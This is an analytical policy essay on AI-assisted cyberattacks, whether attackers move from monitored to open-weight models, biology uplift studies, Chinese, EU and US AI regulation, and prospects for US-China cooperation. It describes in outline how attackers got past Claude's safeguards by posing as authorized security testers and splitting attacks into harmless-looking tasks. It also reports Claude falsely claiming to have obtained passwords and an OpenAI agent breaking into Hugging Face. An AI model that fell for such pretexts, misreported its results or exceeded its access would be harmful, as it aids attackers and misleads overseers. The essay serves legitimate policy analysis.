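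The attacker also asked "Claude" where to sell stolen Korean data and for help with a résumé that gave an age of 26 and a university in Guangdong, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Claude may not have been the model that answered, because users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models.

Later in October, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The group used DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Its targets included foreign ministries and American semiconductor and defense companies.

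Accounts of the damage differ widely. The headline of Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, gives 140 compromised targets, while KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after break-ins at nine organizations. Nine is probably a minimum. KIberblick adds that the group, active since 2021, probably adopted ARTEX to break into more places faster, not because its mission had changed.

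Julien Vehent, a security engineer, concludes from the ARTEX attacks that banning accounts is "a control that only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026), he argues that these attackers needed neither a frontier model nor an unknown software flaw. They guessed passwords, abused trusted applications and asked badly designed services for other people's records. In an earlier case, from June 2025, the Russian military hackers APT28 used malware that got its commands from a small Qwen model during operations against Ukraine.

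Vehent is right that a developer can't ban a private copy, but an attacker who uses an open-weight model may still be a customer of a company that hosts it. APT28's malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face could have cut it off. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so a model's name in a configuration file doesn't show who was running it. Vehent also mentions a China-linked group that installed open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had hacked. Only the victim and its cloud provider were in a position to notice, and the victim was presumably paying for the computing.

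None of these accounts describes an attacker who turned to DeepSeek after an American model refused. The attackers may have chosen it because it was cheap, as Airbnb did with Qwen. That wouldn't count as leakage, because no safeguard had stopped them.

### Attackers who stayed on monitored models

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

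Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned the accounts as it found them, warned the affected organizations, and told the public in November. The group had already broken into a small number of its targets when Anthropic intervened. The company then improved its detection, but it could not see what the operators did after they lost their accounts.

Some capable attackers were still using Claude in 2026. CrowdStrike studied four groups that had left their servers open and had attacked targets between May and August, including health care organizations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED story. They often got past the safeguards by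 presenting the work as authorized security testing, the same excuse that had worked in 2025. One group broke into at least 15 organizations.

These groups had DeepSeek but still did most of their work with Claude, so they evidently didn't think the two were equally good. The case also reflects badly on Claude's safeguards. An attacker who can get past a model's refusals has no need to switch, and a low leakage rate is little reassurance if the safeguard stops few people.

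OpenAI's bans of October 8, 2026 were for propaganda, which a free model should be able to produce nearly as well as ChatGPT. The Record described the bans in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, counting reprints, in about a dozen outlets.

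OpenAI therefore acted after much of the material was already circulating. Both groups could have written it with an open-weight model on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not have monitored them, but they used ChatGPT. Some attackers may stay on monitored services out of convenience or habit, or because they don't much fear getting caught, even when a good substitute is free, but a propagandist who has been banned has little reason not to switch.

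### Watching and refusing

The bans had value even if every operator switched to another model the next day. Anthropic could warn organizations that might not have known about the break-ins, and editors who learn that a journalist doesn't exist can take down that journalist's articles.

Refusing and monitoring can therefore work against each other. A filter that refuses a hacker's first request may send the hacker to a private model, where nobody will see the later ones. A developer that monitored without refusing would see them all, but its model would be helping with the attack in the meantime. Anthropic's 2025 case suggests that this can do serious harm, since the group had already broken into several organizations before the company understood what was going on. This tradeoff is a reasonable argument for refusing fewer borderline requests, but only if developers keep monitoring.

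Some monitoring doesn't depend on the model. The NCSC says that programs like ARTEX are currently noisy and easy to detect, though later ones may be built for stealth. The FBI tells organizations to look for sudden bursts of traffic and for the word "artex" in the label that software sends when it visits a website, though an attacker can quickly change that label.

Vehent is less optimistic about detection. In the Korean attacks, each request looked normal, and the traffic came from dozens of addresses in several countries. A bank could have detected the attack only by noticing a pattern, such as one session working through customer numbers in order. Still, a bank that learns to spot such patterns is protected whether the attacker uses Claude, DeepSeek or no AI at all.

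### Why nobody knows the leakage rate

What outsiders learn about an attacker's choice of model depends on how they find out about the attack.

| Case | Models | How the choice of model came to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic looked at its own users |
| Russian and Iranian propaganda | ChatGPT | OpenAI looked at its own users |
| Four hacking groups, May to August 2026 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | The groups left their servers open |
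| South Korean banks | Mostly DeepSeek, also GLM-5.3 and Grok | The attacker left servers open |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and another commercial model | The group left a server open some of the time |

OpenAI's reports necessarily cover people who used OpenAI's models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* makes the same point about Anthropic's reports, and adds that the most sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. CrowdStrike's cases don't have this bias, but they overrepresent careless attackers. A group that secures its servers and runs its own model appears in neither kind of report.

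Some algebra shows how little the two kinds of report establish together. Let B be the number of attempts that safeguards stop, and ℓ the leakage rate. Let N be the number of attacks by people who used open-weight models from the start, and d the share of all open-model attacks in which investigators identify the model. If each relocated attempt becomes one attack, investigators will find

O = d × (ℓB + N)

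attacks with open-weight models. Suppose that B is 100 and O is 40. If investigators find every such attack, ℓ could be anything from 0, with all 40 attackers having started on open models, to 40 percent. If they find half, there were 80 attacks, and ℓ could be as high as 80 percent. Developers know something about B, and security companies know something about O. Nobody knows N or d.

The rise in attacks with open-weight models since September is therefore compatible with either a very low leakage rate or a high one.

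### What evidence could settle it

The most useful records would cover the same attacker before and after a refusal or a ban. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the AI agents' work from Vapor Panda's server, and Claude Code session histories from the Korean case. If enough seized or exposed servers held such files, researchers could measure the leakage rate directly, at least for careless attackers, by counting how many of those refused by one model finished the same job with another. The files would also show how well the second model did the job compared with the first, which is the other number the formula needs.

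Developers could help answer this question by sharing what they know about the accounts they ban. The FBI's December warning lists about 100 internet addresses linked to recent attacks. If Anthropic and OpenAI compared such lists with their own banned accounts, they would learn how many of the people they had banned were still carrying out attacks. Addresses alone would not be enough, since the FBI warns that cloud companies reassign them, but developers also know which organizations an account was targeting and how its user phrased instructions.

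Decoy servers would avoid the bias towards careless attackers. In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, set up deliberately vulnerable servers containing hidden instructions that an AI agent might follow and a human would ignore, so a reply that followed them indicated an agent. With a larger network of decoys, researchers might be able to tell models apart by their responses and so measure how often attackers use each one. If the share of attacks using open-weight models jumped after a developer tightened its filters, that would suggest the filters had pushed attackers to those models.

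Black-market prices are also evidence of which models attackers prefer. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell custom models and models with their safeguards disabled. If criminals pay more for resold access to Claude than it costs them to run GLM-5.3, they must think Claude is worth at least that much more to them. Low prices would be harder to interpret, because a reseller using stolen accounts can undercut everybody.

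### How much harm is there to prevent?

A leakage rate matters only if the safeguard was preventing something, and safeguards may not prevent many attacks like those the NCSC has seen this autumn. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. A mid-range open-weight model is good enough for such attacks, so a stricter filter on Claude would hardly have reduced them. But Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, summarizes evidence from Anthropic that AI has let unskilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. These unskilled attackers may be less able to manage with a worse model.

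*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on novices in biology. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet, and both worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

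Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence for or against a moderate effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, instead of the four who did, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made them somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

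For a rare catastrophe, that range matters a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that without AI the world should expect 0.1 serious biological attacks by novices per decade, and that AI multiplies each attempt's chance of success by r. The number of extra attacks is then

0.1 × (r − 1).

At r = 1.4 this is 0.04 per decade, and at 2.62 it is 0.16. If an attack could kill a million people, even the smaller figure means an expected 40,000 deaths. We can't infer r for an actual attack from the trial, because attackers would also have to acquire materials, avoid detection and do much else that the participants didn't.

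A second study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), found a much larger effect when novices solved difficult biology problems at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

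The two results are consistent if laboratory work takes hands-on skill as well as knowing what to do. They don't show that the gap will last. Both studies used models that are now old, and a model that watches through a camera and corrects mistakes might help with the hands-on work where written answers didn't.

If nine in ten novices got what they wanted from monitored models, the safeguards on those models were not preventing much either, and few novices would have had a reason to look elsewhere. The developers have since changed their models and filters, so that figure needs updating as much as the laboratory trial does.

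A new trial could also measure how much an attacker loses by switching. It would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with a frontier model whose safeguards were off, and one with the best open-weight model. Suppose that 5 percent of the first group finished, 15 percent of the second and 11 percent of the third. The open-weight model would then provide

(11 − 5) ÷ (15 − 5) = 60 percent

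of the frontier model's help. With so few people finishing, the trial would need far more than 153 participants to tell 11 percent from 15. At 80 percent power, the usual standard, it would take more than 1,000 in each of those two groups, so researchers would do better to measure progress through the individual steps.

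## Are China and other jurisdictions without oversight?

An attacker who switches to DeepSeek or GLM-5.3 is using a model from China, which began regulating AI before the United States did. A Chinese company can't open a chatbot to the public without an official review. But the review covers services inside China and is mostly about what the chatbot says, so it does little to stop a hacker in another country who has downloaded the weights.

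### What a public service in China must do

China has three main sets of AI rules. The 2021 rules cover recommendation algorithms, which decide what a video app or shopping site shows next. The 2022 rules cover "deep synthesis", meaning images, sound, video and text that software has generated or altered. The 2023 rules cover generative AI services such as chatbots.

Before a company in China can launch its language model as a chatbot, it must complete a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company is then responsible for the chatbot's output and training data, and the CAC can fine it, suspend the service or blacklist it. The company must also display the filing number in the product and, since September 2025, label the chatbot's output as AI-generated. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that companies had completed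 filing for more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

The first chatbots opened to the Chinese public under these rules in August 2023, so the CAC has accepted about

700 ÷ 28 = 25

models a month. The review clearly doesn't stop most companies, but the total doesn't show how long each one waited or how many gave up. The American state laws have no equivalent, since a developer there needs nobody's approval to launch.

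### Political content and dangerous capabilities

Information control was a central goal of all three rules, according to Carnegie Endowment (2023). Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the first two to the Communist Party's long-standing worries about online content.

The technical standard for the security assessment, issued in February 2024, reflects this. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that threatens state power or "core socialist values" and continuing with discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. The company has to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. With 500 questions, it may answer no more than

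500 × 0.05 = 25.

The company must also write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. American developers have no such legal limit on refusing legitimate requests.

Under the standard, companies should also watch for people using their models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no threshold for either kind of misuse. A model could therefore meet every threshold and still help a hacker. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten hacking tasks without stating a criminal purpose, the model refused none of them.

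Official guidance goes further than the binding rules. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from 2025, warns that misuse could lead to "even catastrophic risks" (quoted in Sheehan 2026, *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*). But Sheehan cautions against reading too much into official talk of early warning and emergency response. China's first technical document on generative AI emergencies mainly covered harmful content, with some material on data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

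China continues to add rules on AI. On April 3, 2026, its industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics reviews of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The measures build on a system in which institutions mostly review themselves. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes further measures in July on ethics, AI agents and human-like chatbots.

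China's amended Cybersecurity Law now has an article directing the state to strengthen AI risk prevention and supervision. The article creates no detailed duties for companies, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The national legislature put AI legislation on its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no draft of a general AI law.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says China imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. Officials treated the safety of these models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and Lu thinks the officials' tone changed as the models approached the frontier. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more capability testing before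 release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

For now, Chinese developers mostly choose their own safeguards against hacking and biological weapons, as American developers do. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI and delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, though none of the rules above required any of this.

### Where Chinese oversight stops

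The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. Oversight of a Chinese model therefore depends on how someone uses it. A person in Shanghai who uses the developer's chatbot gets a service that has passed the assessment and blocks what the CAC wants blocked. If someone in São Paulo uses the developer's overseas service, the company can monitor the account, but the measures don't require it to. If someone runs downloaded weights on a private server, neither the developer nor the CAC can monitor that use.

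Graham Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the weights carry some political censorship. But a user who can train away a refusal to write malware can also train away a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

Webster doubts that Beijing sees downloaded models as a political threat. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience has to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, so officials could probably trace a dissident whether or not AI wrote the message. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. China can therefore tightly control political speech at home while leaving the same models available to hackers abroad.

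### The debate over open weights

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials didn't consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

They have good reasons to like open release. It puts Chinese technology into foreign products, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and helps startups attract investors and staff. It also suits companies that are short of chips, because users who download a model supply their own computing power. Schaefer adds that open release could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce.

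But officials may change their minds if the models become more dangerous. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models approach the risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. Webster also thinks cyber threats to China's interests could lead to a clampdown. Attackers could use a published model against Chinese banks and ministries, which also run software with flaws.

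By the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry was leading talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. The talks covered closed, open-weight and unreleased models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, as Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports. Companies reportedly warned regulators against tighter controls (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

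Observers therefore looked for a signal when China's president spoke in Shanghai on July 17. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in the first of four points. The second was about keeping AI "secure and controllable".

Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with listeners who concluded that China was increasing its commitment to open weights whatever the risk. The Chinese phrase for "open source and openness" goes back to a national AI plan of 2017, before large language models existed, and Xi followed the phrase immediately with the demand for control.

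Sheehan's reading is close to Webster's. He notes that China had used almost the same line about open source in 2023, and he would have expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed. Xi ended with a call to "forestall loss of control", but in Chinese policy "control" can mean control by the state as well as human control over machines, so the phrase doesn't prove that he shares Western fears of rogue AI. The cautious reading seems better, because three months later the government proposed rules that would restrict some transfers of AI technology but not others.

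### The export controls of October 16

China's draft would add 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and require a license for the other 26 (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). Companies could not export AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and would need a license to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

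The technology behind a large model would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 荣智慧's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks among the top ten.

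The controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so most of these models escape them. The published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro remain free to use, but ERNIE 5.0 doesn't qualify because its weights are private. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) contrasts the controls with GLM-5.3, which is good at finding and exploiting flaws and was already available for download.

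The draft also leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and developer interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order of June did nearly the opposite by cutting foreigners off from a service. Under the Chinese draft, both companies and criminals in Brazil would keep their access to DeepSeek's service.

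The exemption may not cover a model's first release, because an unpublished model isn't yet public. The commerce ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some would need a license. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. If such registration becomes routine, Beijing will have a chance to stop a release before publication. But the conditions for large models concern size, computing power, rank and the use of sensitive Chinese data. They don't cover whether the model would help a novice make a weapon, or what happens when somebody removes its refusals.

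The ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times put more weight on keeping core technology from leaking. Licensing that protects trade secrets could delay a dangerous release, but regulators could also approve one quickly if the developer had no secrets to lose. The public could comment until November 15, and companies have to register certain transfers in the meantime.

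China has also blocked the sale of a company that had moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks. The government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said it would stay independent. Redwood Research had no example of a government stopping a frontier developer from leaving, and Manus isn't quite one either, since it became known for an agent, not a frontier model. Still, the case shows that moving the head office doesn't necessarily put a company beyond its home government's reach.

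### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". These developers must test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

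The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft and in California's SB 53. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about

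6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities, but it has to decide to do so. China's condition on rank would catch an efficient model more easily.

Publishing the weights doesn't excuse a developer from these duties. The Act spares open-source developers some paperwork unless their model has systemic risk, and it applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. Z.ai therefore has the same duties there as OpenAI on paper, but a fine based on turnover deters a company with European revenue more than one that gives its model away. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but copies already downloaded would remain on people's computers.

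People who modify a model mostly escape too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only by using more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model at the threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An H200 chip running flat out for ten hours, about what one of the attacks on the Deep Ignorance models took, performs roughly

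10^15 × 36,000 = 3.6 × 10^19

operations, some 90,000 times fewer. Removing a large model's refusals would take more than that, but usually nowhere near a third of its training.

| | Public services at home | Released weights | Users abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Mainly the developers, under three state laws and voluntary federal testing | The developer assesses the risk before release; nobody monitors private copies | The developer monitors accounts; Washington can cut off access, as it did in June |
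| China | The CAC, through security assessments and filings | Some releases may need registration or a license; nobody monitors private copies | The developer can monitor accounts; the draft controls exempt online services |
| European Union | The Commission for the largest models, national authorities for many uses | The developer has duties if the model has systemic risk; nobody monitors private copies | The developer; the Act mainly concerns models and uses in the EU |

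### National models built on Chinese weights

Some governments now build their own models on Chinese weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Rio de Janeiro. Rio's city government published an open model built on Qwen in mid-June, just after the American order against Anthropic. They see the release as a response to the order.

A national model can have more oversight than an ordinary download. The ministry or company that runs it is subject to local law and can add filters, keep records and ban accounts. But the model retains most of the original's knowledge, and a city government is unlikely to have anything like AISI's team for testing hacking ability. If the operator publishes the new weights, as Rio did, they are as hard to control as the originals.

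Taiwan, by contrast, is developing a language model based on its government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. This gives Taiwan more control over what the model learns, but it also has to do more of the work itself.

### What China's progress under regulation proves

Graylin and Rosenwasser cite China's record to argue against the idea that regulating AI at home would amount to unilateral disarmament. Chinese companies must pass a review before they launch a public service, yet they have come within months of the frontier. These facts refute the claims that China doesn't regulate AI and that compulsory review before launch necessarily halts an industry.

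It doesn't show that the review costs nothing, because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have gone without it. Suppose the rules had slowed them by 10 percent from August 2023 to June 2026, a period of 34 months. They would have lost

34 × 0.1 = 3.4 months.

CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the American frontier in general ability. China's rules could account for more than three months of that lag, to use an invented figure, but the lag is equally compatible with the rules having caused no delay.

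China's experience is also a poor guide to how much American proposals would burden developers. The Chinese review concerns a finished service and consists largely of questions about content, so a company can keep training its next model while it waits. Testing whether a model can break into a hardened network takes longer than reviewing content and needs scarcer experts. A power to block a model's release, as in the Senate draft, could burden a developer more than a CAC filing does.

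China's pace has also depended on distillation, which helped its developers, and a shortage of chips, which held them back. The government made the shortage worse. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't sprinting towards artificial general intelligence. China may equally be preparing for a longer race, accepting weaker models now to build a chip industry that Washington can't cut off. Either way, Beijing was willing to slow its own developers for something it valued more, which counts against the claim by some American officials that China will never slow down.

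## Can rivals cooperate against misuse they both fear?

Beijing might also restrict its developers because it fears that criminals and terrorists could use Chinese models against China. A ransomware gang with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 can attack a hospital in Chengdu or Cleveland, and a virus made with a model's help would spread across borders. On this argument, the United States and China would each be safer if neither country's developers published the most dangerous models. Neither country can achieve that alone, because an attacker needs only one capable model.

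Rivals have cooperated before against misuse they both feared. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of agreements between China and the United States to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency.

American controls on AI chips grew partly out of a worry about misuse, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. The essay argues that the first advocates of controlling computing power were concerned about misuse in general, including by terrorists, but came to focus almost entirely on China. It argues that this was a mistake, because no worldwide guardrails can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The spread of Chinese open-weight models since then has strengthened that last point, whatever one thinks of the chip controls.

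The two countries don't face the same danger, though. The known attackers who used DeepSeek's models this autumn went after South Korean banks and the foreign targets of a Chinese espionage group. An American security company found both cases and could easily have missed attacks inside China. Still, Beijing may reasonably think that hackers using Chinese models mostly hurt people in other countries. The two governments' interests overlap more in biology, since neither could control where an epidemic spread or be sure of keeping it out, but the evidence that models help attackers is also weakest there.

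### Two games

Whether rivals hold back because of a danger they share depends on how large the danger is compared with the reward for ignoring it. In an example with invented numbers, countries A and B can each publish the weights of a very capable model or withhold them. A country that publishes alone gains 3, in customers and influence, and the other loses 2. If both publish, neither gains an advantage. Misuse harms each country by H if either publishes, and by the same amount if both do, because an attacker needs only one published model.

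| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff if H = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | A's payoff if H = 4 (assurance game) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Publish | Hold back | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Hold back | Publish | −2 − 1 = −3 | −2 − 4 = −6 |
| Publish | Publish | −1 | −4 |

B faces the same payoffs, so when H is 1, each country does better by publishing whether or not the other does. Both therefore publish and end up with −1, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worth little unless somebody can punish a country for breaking it.

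When H is 4, A does best by copying B. If B holds back, A would only hurt itself by publishing. This is an assurance game, in which neither side wants to cheat but each may publish because it expects the other to. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then A should hold back too when

p > 2 ÷ (H − 1).

With H at 4, A has to be at least 67 percent confident in B. With H at 10, 22 percent is enough.

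The dilemma becomes an assurance game once H exceeds 3, the gain from publishing alone. Misuse has to hurt the country that publishes, and its government has to believe this. It also helps if an agreement covers only a few very dangerous capabilities, because a country loses less business by holding those back than by holding back every strong model. Finally, no third country can be close to publishing an equally good model, because A and B would then suffer the misuse anyway, and each might as well publish and take the customers.

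By these tests, hacking looks closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Publishing a model that is good at code brings large gains, the harm may fall mostly abroad, and capable models are already public. Help with making a pathogen looks closer to the assurance game, if the danger is real.

### What the two governments have agreed

The current talks go back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* includes views from specialists who were less sure how useful the new channels would be.

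In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

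Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the results, which lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits (with a session due in November) and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two militaries also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications.

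The White House published much the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed on the name, though the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

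Some experts had expected about this much. Most of the short comments in the Center for European Policy Analysis's *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) predicted little progress. One contributor, Kevin Allison, thought the best possible outcome was a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to deal with its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast. The meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen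 even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The next day, Bessent gave the American account of what Trump and Xi had agreed, in an interview relayed by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not act alone in "major military actions". The second phrase would allow an AI system to act alone in minor ones. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding builds on a promise Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

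Even a precise military agreement would cover only what the two governments do with their own systems, so it would not keep criminals from getting a model. Of everything the leaders have announced, only the incident channel bears directly on misuse, and the two governments have not yet agreed on what to share through it.

Allies have cooperated much more than rivals have. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their work shows that two governments can combine their methods and publish one assessment, but not that rivals would do so, because Britain and the United States already share intelligence that neither would show to China.

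### What rivals could share

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they should then build ways to check each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Both companies sell closed models, and Roytburg notes that the testing requirements they favor would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet.

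Bucknall and colleagues sort such proposals by four risks. Working with a rival on AI safety can make everybody's models more capable, help the rival more than others, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They judge that verification methods and written protocols carry less of these risks than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. They also distinguish collaboration, in which countries work together, from coordination, in which countries pursue the same goal separately and need to trust each other much less.

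Incident warnings are the most modest proposal. If the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an attack by the American government, and a prompt warning could have prevented retaliation. The warning would reveal that an American company had lost control of a model, and perhaps how quickly the company noticed. It would not have to include the model's weights or the flaw the model exploited, though a victim would want to know the flaw.

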